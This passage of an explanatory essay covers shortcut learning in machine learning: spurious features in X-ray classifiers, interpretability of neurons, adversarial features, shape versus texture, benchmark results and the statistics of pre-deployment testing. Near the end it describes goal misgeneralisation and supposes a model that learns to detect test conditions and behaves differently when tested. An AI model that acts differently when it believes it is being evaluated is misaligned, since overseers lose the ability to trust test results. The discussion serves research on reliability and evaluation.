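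In balanced data, a yes-or-no attribute with a utility of 0.05 would agree with the diagnosis only about 63 percent of the time. To see what such a weak link could do, the team added an artificial mark to the pictures, trained classifiers with it, and then reversed its link to the diagnosis. The classifiers' ranking score, the measure used in the photoacoustic study, fell by about 0.2. The result in that study was similar. The machine matched the diagnosis for 30 of 48 people, also about 63 percent, and a full reversal lowered the score by 0.18. Both drops describe a worst case, since links seldom reverse completely.

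The tool also works on text and tables. In 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for language that stigmatises patients, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. In records of 34,386 intensive care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were gaps in the data, such as an unrecorded temperature.

An audit of this kind shows which features a model could exploit, but not whether a trained model uses them. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, checked an earlier version against hundreds of trained models and found that it reliably identified nearly invisible artefacts that biased them. More seriously, the tool examines only recorded attributes. Mathias Unberath, a senior member of the team, gives the example of rulers, which often appear in photographs from cancer clinics. If nobody had recorded the rulers, the audit could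 not list them, though it might still flag the clinic.

### Reading the network's own units

A more ambitious approach is to inspect the network's neurons, the units that each compute one number and pass it on. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). Researchers therefore trained a second kind of model, called a sparse autoencoder, to break up the activity of many neurons into features that people could understand.

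In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this pessimism was mostly a mistake. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction, or pole, separately. Cammarata's audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, suggest that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

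Others have since found supporting evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, sampled what each neuron contributes to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoders.

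The most detailed measurements come from Cammarata's company, Goodfire. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish random text from passages that made the neuron fire with 95 percent accuracy. When a neuron was switched off, simulating it from its description repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired.

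If these results hold up, an inspector could find a neuron that responds to a suspicious cue, read what it contributes, and switch it off to see which answers change. This is better evidence than a heat map because the inspector intervenes on the network's own mechanism. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

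An inspector could not use these results to declare a model free of shortcuts. A network with a million neurons has two million poles. If 3 percent of them are not understood, that leaves 60,000, and a shortcut might need only one. An average rise in error of 2.9 percent could also hide a large change on a few rare inputs. And 95 percent accuracy means less for a neuron that seldom fires. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and its description is wrong about 5 percent of the passages that make it fire and 5 percent of those that don't, then only about 2 percent of the passages the description picks out will make the neuron fire.

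A neuron can also promote a single concept in response to more than one kind of input. Shone and Dunlap found one that promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Similarly, a neuron in an X-ray classifier could promote "pneumonia" in response to either opacity or the marker. Inspecting only what the neuron promotes would show a single concept and would not reveal that it uses the shortcut.

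Critics doubt that the field has progressed as far as Cammarata suggests. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's switching-off test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs at each step fell from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent as size increased, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Someone inspecting a larger model therefore has more neurons to examine at each step, even if every neuron is legible.

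Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and tracing the causes of bad behaviour. Nobody should therefore expect a complete inventory of a leading model's features soon. The team is not conceding that full understanding is impossible, since its stated reasons are mostly about urgency.

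### Whether an inspection can be complete

No existing method proves that an inspector has found every feature a system uses, and predicting the system's answers well does not prove it. At the training hospitals, the marker and the opacity agree in 86 percent of cases, so an inspector who wrongly believed that the marker rule used opacity would still predict 86 percent of its answers correctly.

One good reply from defenders is that a complete list of features may be unnecessary, because a system can use an irrelevant feature harmlessly. Vandenburgh imagines a model that has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant *y* that is 0 or 1. It calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers 1 if *z* is above 0.5. When both inputs are 1, an explanation would reasonably highlight *y*, which raises *z* from 1 to 1.3. But *y* never changes the answer, and the model is always right.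 An irrelevant feature matters only if it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. For the same reason, finding that a system uses an irrelevant feature is only provisional evidence of a fault.

The other reply is that inspectors can measure how often they miss things. Someone plants shortcuts in a set of models, as Pavlak and colleagues did with artefacts in images, and the inspectors search without knowing what is there. If they found 20 out of 20 independently planted shortcuts, we could be 95 percent confident that they find at least 86 percent of shortcuts of that kind. This is much better than no error rate, but natural shortcuts may be harder to find than planted ones, and researchers can only plant shortcuts they have thought of.

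Even after a complete inspection, someone would have to decide which features the classifier should use. At the training hospitals, the marker has a utility of 0.71 and the opacity 0.53, before any adjustment for chance, and a network could easily detect both. If the hospitals had recorded both as attributes, G-AUDIT would flag both and rank the marker as the greater risk. Drenkow and colleagues accept that experts in the field must still judge whether a flagged attribute is a reasonable feature or a flaw in the data. In this case, someone has to know that a scanner prints the marker and a diseased lung produces the opacity, and decide that the classifier should rely only on the opacity.

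## Whether relevance can be settled apart from purpose and setting

A developer who says the classifier should ignore the marker might be stating a fact about lungs and scanners, or deciding what the classifier is for. If relevance is a matter of fact, one list of relevant features could serve everyone who wants to detect pneumonia, but if the developer decides it, a new use may need a new list even when the patients and scanners stay the same.

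### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Statistics has a definition that favours the factual answer. A correlation is spurious if it is not causal, for instance because it arose by chance or because some third thing causes both of the things that go together. But machine learning researchers seldom use this definition. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that relied on causal ideas. More often, the papers objected to correlations on four other grounds:

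| Ground for objecting | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails on new data | 126 (44%) | Cues that work on photographs of objects but not on sketches of them |
| The feature is irrelevant to the task | 104 (36%) | Flowers, as a sign that a picture shows an insect |
| Using the feature does harm | 80 (28%) | Mentions of gay or lesbian people, as a sign of abusive comments |
| A person would not use the feature | 53 (18%) | An animal's texture, used instead of its shape |
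| The link is not causal | 12 (4%) | Brightness at night, as a sign of the tide |

Some papers fall under more than one ground. The causal definition is rare partly because it is hard to apply. The usual test of a causal link is to change one thing and see whether the other changes, which nobody can do with a fixed set of training images.

The choice of grounds for calling a feature irrelevant seems unimportant in the best-known cases, because all the grounds lead to the same conclusion. Zech and colleagues, for instance, found that their pneumonia network was detecting a metal token that staff place on the patient before taking the X-ray. The token has nothing to do with lungs, its position varies between hospitals, no doctor would diagnose from it, and the resulting errors could hurt patients.

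It matters more for a filter that removes abusive comments. Minority groups attract a large share of online abuse, so a mention of one predicts abuse, and Bell and Wang describe this link as stable. The feature is therefore acceptable if the test is whether the link holds on new data, but spurious if the test is harm. Suppose that 30 percent of comments mentioning a group are abusive, against 5 percent of other comments, and that a rude phrase is three times as common in abusive comments as in harmless ones. A comment with the phrase then has a 56 percent chance of being abusive if it mentions the group and a 14 percent chance if it doesn't. The filter with the fewest errors deletes comments with the phrase if they mention the group and keeps them if they don't. Of the comments it deletes, 44 percent are harmless, and all of those mention the group. Collecting more data would not reveal a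 mistake, because the objection is to how the errors are distributed.

In the tide example, the moon's phase affects both the tides and how bright the nights are, so brightness could predict the tides fairly well. But lighting up a harbour would not move the water. Brightness is therefore relevant to forecasting the tide but not to changing it.

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". Their survey is good evidence that researchers use the word in several ways, often without saying which, but weaker evidence that a given case has no right answer, since people can also disagree about facts.

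### Features that matter only in some circumstances

Even with a fixed purpose, a feature can be relevant in one setting and not in another. In *Contextual Reliability*, Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car and the speed of cars in the next lane. Usually the self-driving car should ignore their speed. If one of them runs a red light, it should not follow, and if one slows down to turn left, it has no reason to brake when going straight on. At a pedestrian crossing, however, a car that brakes in the next lane may be stopping for someone the self-driving car cannot see. A system that either always ignored the next lane or always used it would therefore be dangerous in some settings.

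Ghosal and colleagues call such a situation a context, and ask for a rule that does well in all of them. If ℓ measures the error, *f* is the rule with settings θ, and P*ₖ,c* is the distribution of group *k* in context *c*, training should

minimise over θ the largest value, over all *k* and *c*, of E[ℓ(*f*(*x*; θ), *y*)] for (*x*, *y*) from P*ₖ,c*

A feature is relevant in a context if the best rule for that context changes its output when the feature changes. This definition is precise, but it makes relevance depend on which errors the loss function ℓ penalises and which contexts someone has included.

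Their method has people mark the relevant features in a small share of the training examples. One network learns to predict these marks for any input. A second network learns the task while the training procedure scrambles or blanks out the features the first network marks as irrelevant.

They tested the new method on pictures of water birds and land birds, where the background is usually a distraction. They blurred and cropped about 5 percent of the birds so that the background became useful there. Accuracy in the worst group was 67 percent with ordinary training, 60 percent with a standard method for protecting the worst group that ignored whether the bird was clear, and 73 percent with the new method, using marks on a tenth of the pictures. They also ran a test on real driving data, in which people had marked which other road users a driver would pay attention to. Using a fifth of those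 marks reduced the error in predicting a vehicle's path by about 5 percent compared with ordinary training, a modest gain.

People still judge relevance here, but one example at a time, which is much easier than listing what is relevant in advance. A driver, for instance, can look at a scene and point to the cars that matter without being able to describe every kind of scene beforehand. The method does not try to handle contexts missing from the training data.

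The driving example shows that relevance depends on the setting, but not that it depends on purpose, since the aim at the crossing is the same as everywhere else. A defender of the causal answer can explain the whole case by saying that pedestrians cause drivers to brake, and can list "a neighbour braking at a crossing" as a single feature. Listing features this way makes the list much longer, because ten yes-or-no circumstances already give 1,024 combinations, any of which might need its own entry.

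### Using an unstable feature safely

The invariance methods described earlier discard features whose link to the answer varies between environments. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) argues that this wastes information. It proves that a system can sometimes learn to use such a feature in a new environment without labeled examples from it.

Suppose a new hospital sends patients who seem healthy to the machine that prints the marker, so the marker matches the diagnosis in only 5 percent of cases. Half the patients are ill, and opacity matches the diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, as it does everywhere. The developer has scans from this hospital but no diagnoses. If a share *s* of the patients with a marker are ill, the share of patients with a marker who show opacity is 0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*), or 0.1 + 0.8*s*. The developer counts the scans, finds that 14 percent of those with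 a marker show opacity, and calculates that *s* is 0.05. The marker is a sign of health at this hospital, and a rule that predicts health from a marker and illness from its absence is right 95 percent of the time, against 90 percent for opacity alone.

In general, let *Ŷ* be a provisional diagnosis based only on the stable feature, and let ε₁ and ε₀ be the shares of ill and healthy patients that it gets right. Then

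P(ill | marker) = (P(*Ŷ* = ill | marker) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

The system then combines the two features by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of illness among all patients. A patient with both opacity and a marker at this hospital has a 32 percent chance of pneumonia. The guarantee requires enough unlabelled scans and four further conditions:

- The stable feature has the same relation to the diagnosis at the new hospital as at the old ones.
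- It predicts the diagnosis there better than chance. Otherwise ε₀ + ε₁ is 1, and the formula divides by zero.
- The stable and unstable features are independent among ill patients, and also among healthy ones.
- The probabilities that the system assigns from the stable feature match the real frequencies.

The independence condition is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose the machine that prints the marker also makes images paler, so that 60 percent of its scans seem to show opacity although only half its patients are ill. The calculation would then put the share of ill patients at 62.5 percent, and no one could detect the error from the unlabelled scans alone.

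*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports that adapting to the test environment raised its method's accuracy from 70.6 to 88.1 percent on the coloured digits used to test invariant risk minimisation. A network trained on labelled test data scored 89.9 percent. The method also did well on artificial data that broke the independence condition, and it gained two to three points on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. It did no better than other methods on a set of medical images. The paper describes the need for a stable, well-calibrated starting point as perhaps the greatest obstacle in practice.

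If the conditions hold, a developer does not need a complete list of relevant features, because one trustworthy feature is enough to work out how to use the others. But the developer has to be right that this feature is trustworthy.

### Features that people cannot perceive

A list written by people is also limited to features that people can name. Adversarial examples are inputs altered very slightly to make a classifier fail. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of them work by changing real features that predict the right answer but that people can't see. Until then, most researchers had regarded adversarial examples as aberrations.

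"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature *f* as a function that turns an input into a number, scaled to average zero. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero on average. It is robust if the average stays above zero when each input *x* is given the permitted small change δ that makes *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) smallest. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust.

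Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Take an ordinary picture, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the pixels very slightly until a standard classifier labels the picture "cat".
3. Save the altered picture with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

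| Training pictures | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the version in the last row, every dog might be labeled "cat", so a network that relied on what people see would call dogs cats in the test. The new network still got 43.7 percent right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10 percent, so it must have learned from something else in the pictures. In another experiment, the team rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that an attack-resistant network used. A network trained on those pictures in the ordinary way was much harder to fool.

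Later work narrowed the claim without overturning it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and that a new network learns nothing from, and Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposed that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applied a harder test, whether a network can learn good general-purpose representations from non-robust features alone, and concluded that these are not real features. Most recently, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network.

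If some of these features are real, someone still has to decide whether to rely on them. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects the question to Goodman's puzzle about green and grue, and argues that researchers need a theory of artefacts, which are regular patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. For instance, a passing train's horn seems to drop in pitch although the horn does not change. This effect misleads people who don't know its cause, but those who understand it can use it to measure the train's speed. An imperceptible feature could likewise reveal something about the objects in the pictures or be a by-product of how networks process them, and it might predict well in either case.

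Training networks of very different designs and checking whether they all find a feature would help to rule out by-products of one design. It would not reveal that the X-ray marker is an artefact of the hospital, because the marker really is in the scans and any competent network would find it.

The hardest case comes from medical imaging. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe they cannot see in a scan. On the ranking score used in the photoacoustic study, where 0.5 is guessing, networks trained on one collection of chest X-rays scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on others. The team then tested the obvious explanations. Predictions from body-mass index alone scored 0.55, and those from age, sex, disease and body build together scored about 0.65.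 One ninth of the image usually worked almost as well as the whole. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

Later studies suggest that part of the signal comes from how people take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that view position contributes a good deal, and that the mix of grey levels alone can identify race. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of X-rays in words, attributes most of the networks' success to non-biological differences between the groups, though it compared only White and Asian patients. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of age and sex carried over to other institutions but predictions of race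 did not. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that cropping the images tightly around the heart reduced the accuracy of race predictions almost to chance. The two heart studies used different kinds of image, so they do not refute the X-ray result. The question was also still open for tissue slides as of November 2026. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) notes that earlier work had not established which features carry the information.

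A network that can learn race does not necessarily use it in a diagnosis. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* describes diagnostic networks that encoded race no more strongly than a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that they made little or no use of race as a shortcut. Still, any list of forbidden features may include some that can't be removed from the data. Many developers would list race for a pneumonia classifier, but Gichoya and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove it from the images. They recommend measuring how well a system works for each group instead.

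### Causes or purposes

We can separate the two answers by holding every cause fixed and changing only the purpose. Suppose the marker at the training hospitals shows exactly which patients the staff suspected of having pneumonia, and the staff are right 95 percent of the time. A manager deciding which scans doctors should read first has good reason to use the marker, but a doctor who wants a second opinion does not, because a rule that follows it only repeats what the staff already think. The opacity rule would be far more useful to the doctor because it disagrees with the staff on 14 percent of patients, and those patients include nine out of ten of the staff's mistakes.

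A defender of the causal answer can reply that the doctor is predicting a different target, what the staff have missed, and that causal structure settles which features are relevant to each target. The reply is fair, but somebody has to choose the target. It also doesn't cover the abuse filter, where people can agree about the target, the causes and the setting and still disagree about whether the filter should use mentions of a group.

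Purpose does not fully settle relevance either. If the manager's system moves to a hospital where the marker is unrelated to the diagnosis, it will fail, whatever anyone intended. The most defensible position seems to be that people choose the target, the range of settings and how much each kind of error matters, and causal structure then determines which features will work. A developer can be wrong about which features will work, and Bell and Wang's phrase about the beholder obscures this.

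If causes alone determined which features are relevant, experts could draw up one list for pneumonia and reuse it wherever the causal relations hold, though finding those relations would take experiments or data from many environments. If purposes matter too, each use needs its own list, so a company could not supply a permanent one with its classifier. A hospital that bought the system to sort its queue would need a new list before using it for second opinions.

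## Whether larger and more broadly trained models avoid the problem

People use the same general-purpose model to read charts, summarise contracts and write software, and its developer cannot foresee most of its uses. If each use needs its own list of relevant features, nobody could write all the lists. Supporters of scale reply that a large model trained on enough varied data will mostly learn the right features without a list.

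### The case for scale

A shortcut that works in only a few places loses most of its value in a large and varied collection. Suppose a developer pools scans from 100 hospitals of equal size. The marker agrees with the diagnosis in 95 percent of cases at 20 hospitals and is unrelated to it at the other 80, so it agrees in 59 percent of cases across the pool. Opacity agrees in 90 percent of cases at every hospital. A rule that cannot tell the hospitals apart is now most accurate if it predicts pneumonia whenever there is opacity and not otherwise. A patient with opacity has a 93 percent chance of pneumonia with the marker and an 86 percent chance without it, so the marker no longer changes any diagnosis. The developer can get this result without knowing about the marker or recording which hospital each scan came from.

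Supporters can also point out that the models perform tasks nobody trained them for. Grote and colleagues describe foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of unsorted data, often nearly the whole internet, and then refine on better data from a particular field. Such a model can write on many subjects, at any length and in many styles. A trick that works on only one data set would be little help with so many different tasks.

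Some of the earlier evidence fits this view. D'Amour and colleagues found that the larger classifier, which was trained on far more pictures, was right twice as often on ObjectNet as the standard one.

However, a larger model can also learn where a shortcut works. Networks can identify which machine produced a medical image from a tiny patch of it, so a large one could probably learn to recognise the 20 hospitals where the marker is informative. If it used the marker there and the opacity everywhere else, it would be right 91 percent of the time across the pool, compared with 90 percent if it used only the opacity. It would then fail at a new hospital whose scans look like those from the 20 but whose staff use the scanner differently.

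Dilution also requires the accidental link to vary across the data. If football photographs all over the web are taken at long focal lengths, collecting more of them will not weaken the link between football and focal length. Stojnić and colleagues found that the link between subject and JPEG compression was slightly stronger in the larger version of ImageNet than in the usual one.

### Testing a model that may have seen everything

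Broad training makes it harder to measure how well a model handles new cases. Grote and colleagues ask whether anyone can still test a model on unseen data once it has trained on the whole internet. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 percent of a test's questions and would get 70 percent of the others right. It scores 79 percent, and a developer can't work out its accuracy on the unseen questions without first finding out what share of the answers it memorised.

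They also ask whether the distinction between data inside and outside the training distribution still means anything. A sixth hospital's scans are clearly new to a classifier trained at five others, but a model trained on much of the web may have already seen similar scans in thousands of published articles. Their third question is how to get a precise estimate of performance when a model's uses have no clear bounds. Hoeffding's inequality needs a random sample from the setting of use, and nobody can draw one when that setting includes anything a person might ask.

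Grote and colleagues leave these questions open. Testers can partly answer the first by writing new test questions and keeping them private, but a newly worded question can still closely resemble thousands of old ones. Testers can check whether this resemblance matters by changing a question slightly and seeing if the model still gets it right.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) built a test on this principle. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout but require the same skill. The team gave each of 18 models six tries at every question, without tools, and kept 432 of the questions private.

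The strictest score is the chance that a model gets every question in a family right four times out of four. If *c* of the six tries at a question were correct, the chance that four tries picked from them are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *c*. This gives 1 for six correct tries, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. The family's score is the product over its four questions, so one wrong answer among the 24 cuts it to a third. The table shows the five best models and three others:

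| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best averaged 85.8 percent on the strict score. Scores inevitably fall somewhat from the first column to the second, because 16 tries offer more chances to fail than one. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 right 92.4 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, that figure would be only about 70 percent, so its errors cluster on particular questions. It got 97.9 percent of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5 percent right in all four, so it gets about 2 percent of questions wrong nearly every time, and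 asking again would rarely help. Across all 18 models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

Kelly and colleagues found only a weak tendency for a model that fails one question to fail the others in its family, though the similarity view would lead us to expect this. For the 12 best models, most of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. Models from different companies also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Across all 18 models, 78 of the 108 tries at that question failed, compared with 11 of the 324 tries at the other three combined. The team had checked by hand that all four required the same reasoning. Something about that question misleads most current models, although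 a person would regard it as the same task.

About 73 percent of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction, or by miscounting. Extra reasoning barely helped with these errors. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its strict score from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on visual ones. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical ones.

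A smaller group of errors, about 8 percent of wrong answers, closely fits the definition of a shortcut. In these, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle after someone had changed its key condition. The riddle's wording predicts the textbook answer almost everywhere on the web, so training on more web text would probably strengthen this link. These errors made up less than 1 percent of all answers, and the share is approximate because another AI model assigned the causes.

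These scores do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one existing model had failed it. This makes the test harder than a random sample of easy questions. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, so the selection did not target them directly. Individual people answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, below the leading models' single-try scores on the full set, but they did not repeat the questions or try the variants.

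Models are also improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7 percent on the strict measure, and Fable 5.2 scored 73.7. Size seems to help most with simple procedures on text, where the smallest models made 111 of the 132 errors. But size isn't the only factor, since Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon did better than its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. Supporters of scale are right that these failures are becoming rarer, but those that remain are hard to predict, even from a model's answers to nearly identical questions.

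### Shape and texture

Researchers have argued for a decade about which features networks use to recognise pictures. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained only to name objects in photographs became sensitive to small differences in shape. The networks also predicted people's shape judgments on several sets of images where earlier models had mostly failed.

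*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) tested a network called VGG-19 on 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface texture of a different object. The network's top answer matched the silhouette in only 5 cases, and on average the correct shape ranked 209th among its possible answers. Shape mattered more than texture for man-made and rigid objects, and less for animals.

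In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues popularized the texture explanation with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. When people chose one of the two, they chose the shape about 96 percent of the time. A standard network trained on ImageNet did so about 22 percent of the time. After training on pictures with scrambled textures, the same type of network chose the shape about 81 percent of the time, which suggests that the preference for texture came largely from the training data.

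Burgert and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that forcing a network to choose between two cues is a poor way to measure how much it relies on either. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much worse the networks recognised images. They concluded that these networks mostly use local shape, such as the edges of small parts, and that newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance. Reliance also varied by field, with networks for medical images using colour more and networks for satellite images using texture more.

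A simple classifier shows how both methods can be right. Suppose it gives a label 0.6 points if the texture fits and 0.5 if the shape fits, then picks the label with the most points. Given a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, it always picks "elephant", so the first method would measure a complete bias towards texture. If the texture is removed, "cat" still gets 0.5 points and every other label gets none, so the classifier picks "cat", and the second method would show that it can recognize the cat without texture.

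The researchers also mean different things by "shape". A network may recognise the edge of an ear without detecting how the ear, head and body fit together. By 2024 some networks relied on shape over texture almost as strongly as people do, but were still not very good at detecting how an object's parts were arranged. A good score on the 2019 test therefore does not show that a network recognises whole shapes.

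In September 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a study in the journal *iScience* that tested the recognition of whole shapes more directly. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that the team compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became plain black silhouettes, some showed only a texture, such as fur, and others showed many small objects filling the frame, which kept the details but destroyed the usual outline. No network fully matched the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people on the silhouettes.

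Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that the researchers consider this a structural problem that more data or larger models will not fix. Testing 200 networks rules out a quirk of one design, but if many of them learned from similar photographs, they could share a fault that different photographs would remove. Voss also says the paper's leading hypothesis is that the problem arises because texture reliably predicts the label in the training data, which would make the data at least part of the cause.

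Some evidence suggests that different pictures help. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) found that networks relied less on texture when pictures included shading and shadows, and even less after extra training on pictures in which texture did not indicate the answer. However, the shading helped people mostly with unusual viewpoints and networks mostly with familiar ones. The paper infers that people used the shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while the networks only matched it to similar images.

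Whether larger and more broadly trained models avoid the problem is still disputed. In *ShapeY*, Nam, Rios and Mel (2026) still describe networks as often relying on texture and background, and they introduce a test with 68,200 grey images of 200 objects to measure shape recognition properly. In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) call it an open question whether any current design perceives whole shapes as people do.

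Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether image networks rely on shape or texture, partly because they were measuring different things. They disagree even though both features are easy to name and they can run as many experiments on these networks as they like. This suggests that it will be hard to settle a large model's reliability by agreeing on which features it uses. Whether relying on texture is a fault also depends on the task, since fur is decent evidence of a cat.

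### Systems that act

A system that acts, such as a program that plays a game or completes office tasks, can learn the wrong goal just as a classifier can learn the wrong feature. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system's skills carry over to a new setting, but it uses them to pursue something that coincided with the intended goal only during training.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the character often ran past it to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

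The goals "get the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward on every training level. They would also earn the same reward on any number of new levels with the coin at the end, so a held-out test made up of such levels could not distinguish them. This is another case of underspecification, with the end of the level as the marker. Greater skill can make the outcome worse, because a capable program can take many effective steps toward the wrong goal where a clumsy one would soon get stuck.

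More varied training helps if it separates the two goals, for example by putting the coin in random places. Varying the scenery and obstacles would not separate them, no matter how many versions the developer made. The research on reward seeking suggests that variety may even do harm for some goals.

A shortcut could also affect a model that does not take it. Suppose a model has to work through a long calculation by itself but has access to a calculator program. The model might never open the program and still stop working sooner than it would without the program there. Checking whether the model used the shortcut would then miss the effect.

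The features a model relies on can also include signs that it is being tested. Test questions are often tidier than real requests, with invented names and a single checkable answer. A model trained on many tests could learn to recognise these signs, and its behaviour could come to depend on them even if nobody intended this. An equivalent X-ray classifier would use the opacity on scans with a research label and the marker on all others. It would be right 90 percent of the time on labelled scans from any hospital, but only half the time on ordinary scans from a hospital where the marker is uninformative. A larger test would not reveal this if every scan in it carried the label.

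## What approval before deployment can rest on

Long before anyone settles how to establish a system's reliability, a regulator or a hospital has to decide whether people may use it. The decision usually rests on test results, a written description of the conditions of use, and a plan for monitoring the system once it is in use.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a system fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any *p* that would have made this outcome less than 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*. At this confidence level, the tester can conclude that the failure rate is below about 1 percent after 300 trials without a failure, and below about 0.1 percent after 3,000.

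Some systems have to be far more reliable than that. A common requirement in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure. Showing by testing alone that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running day and night.

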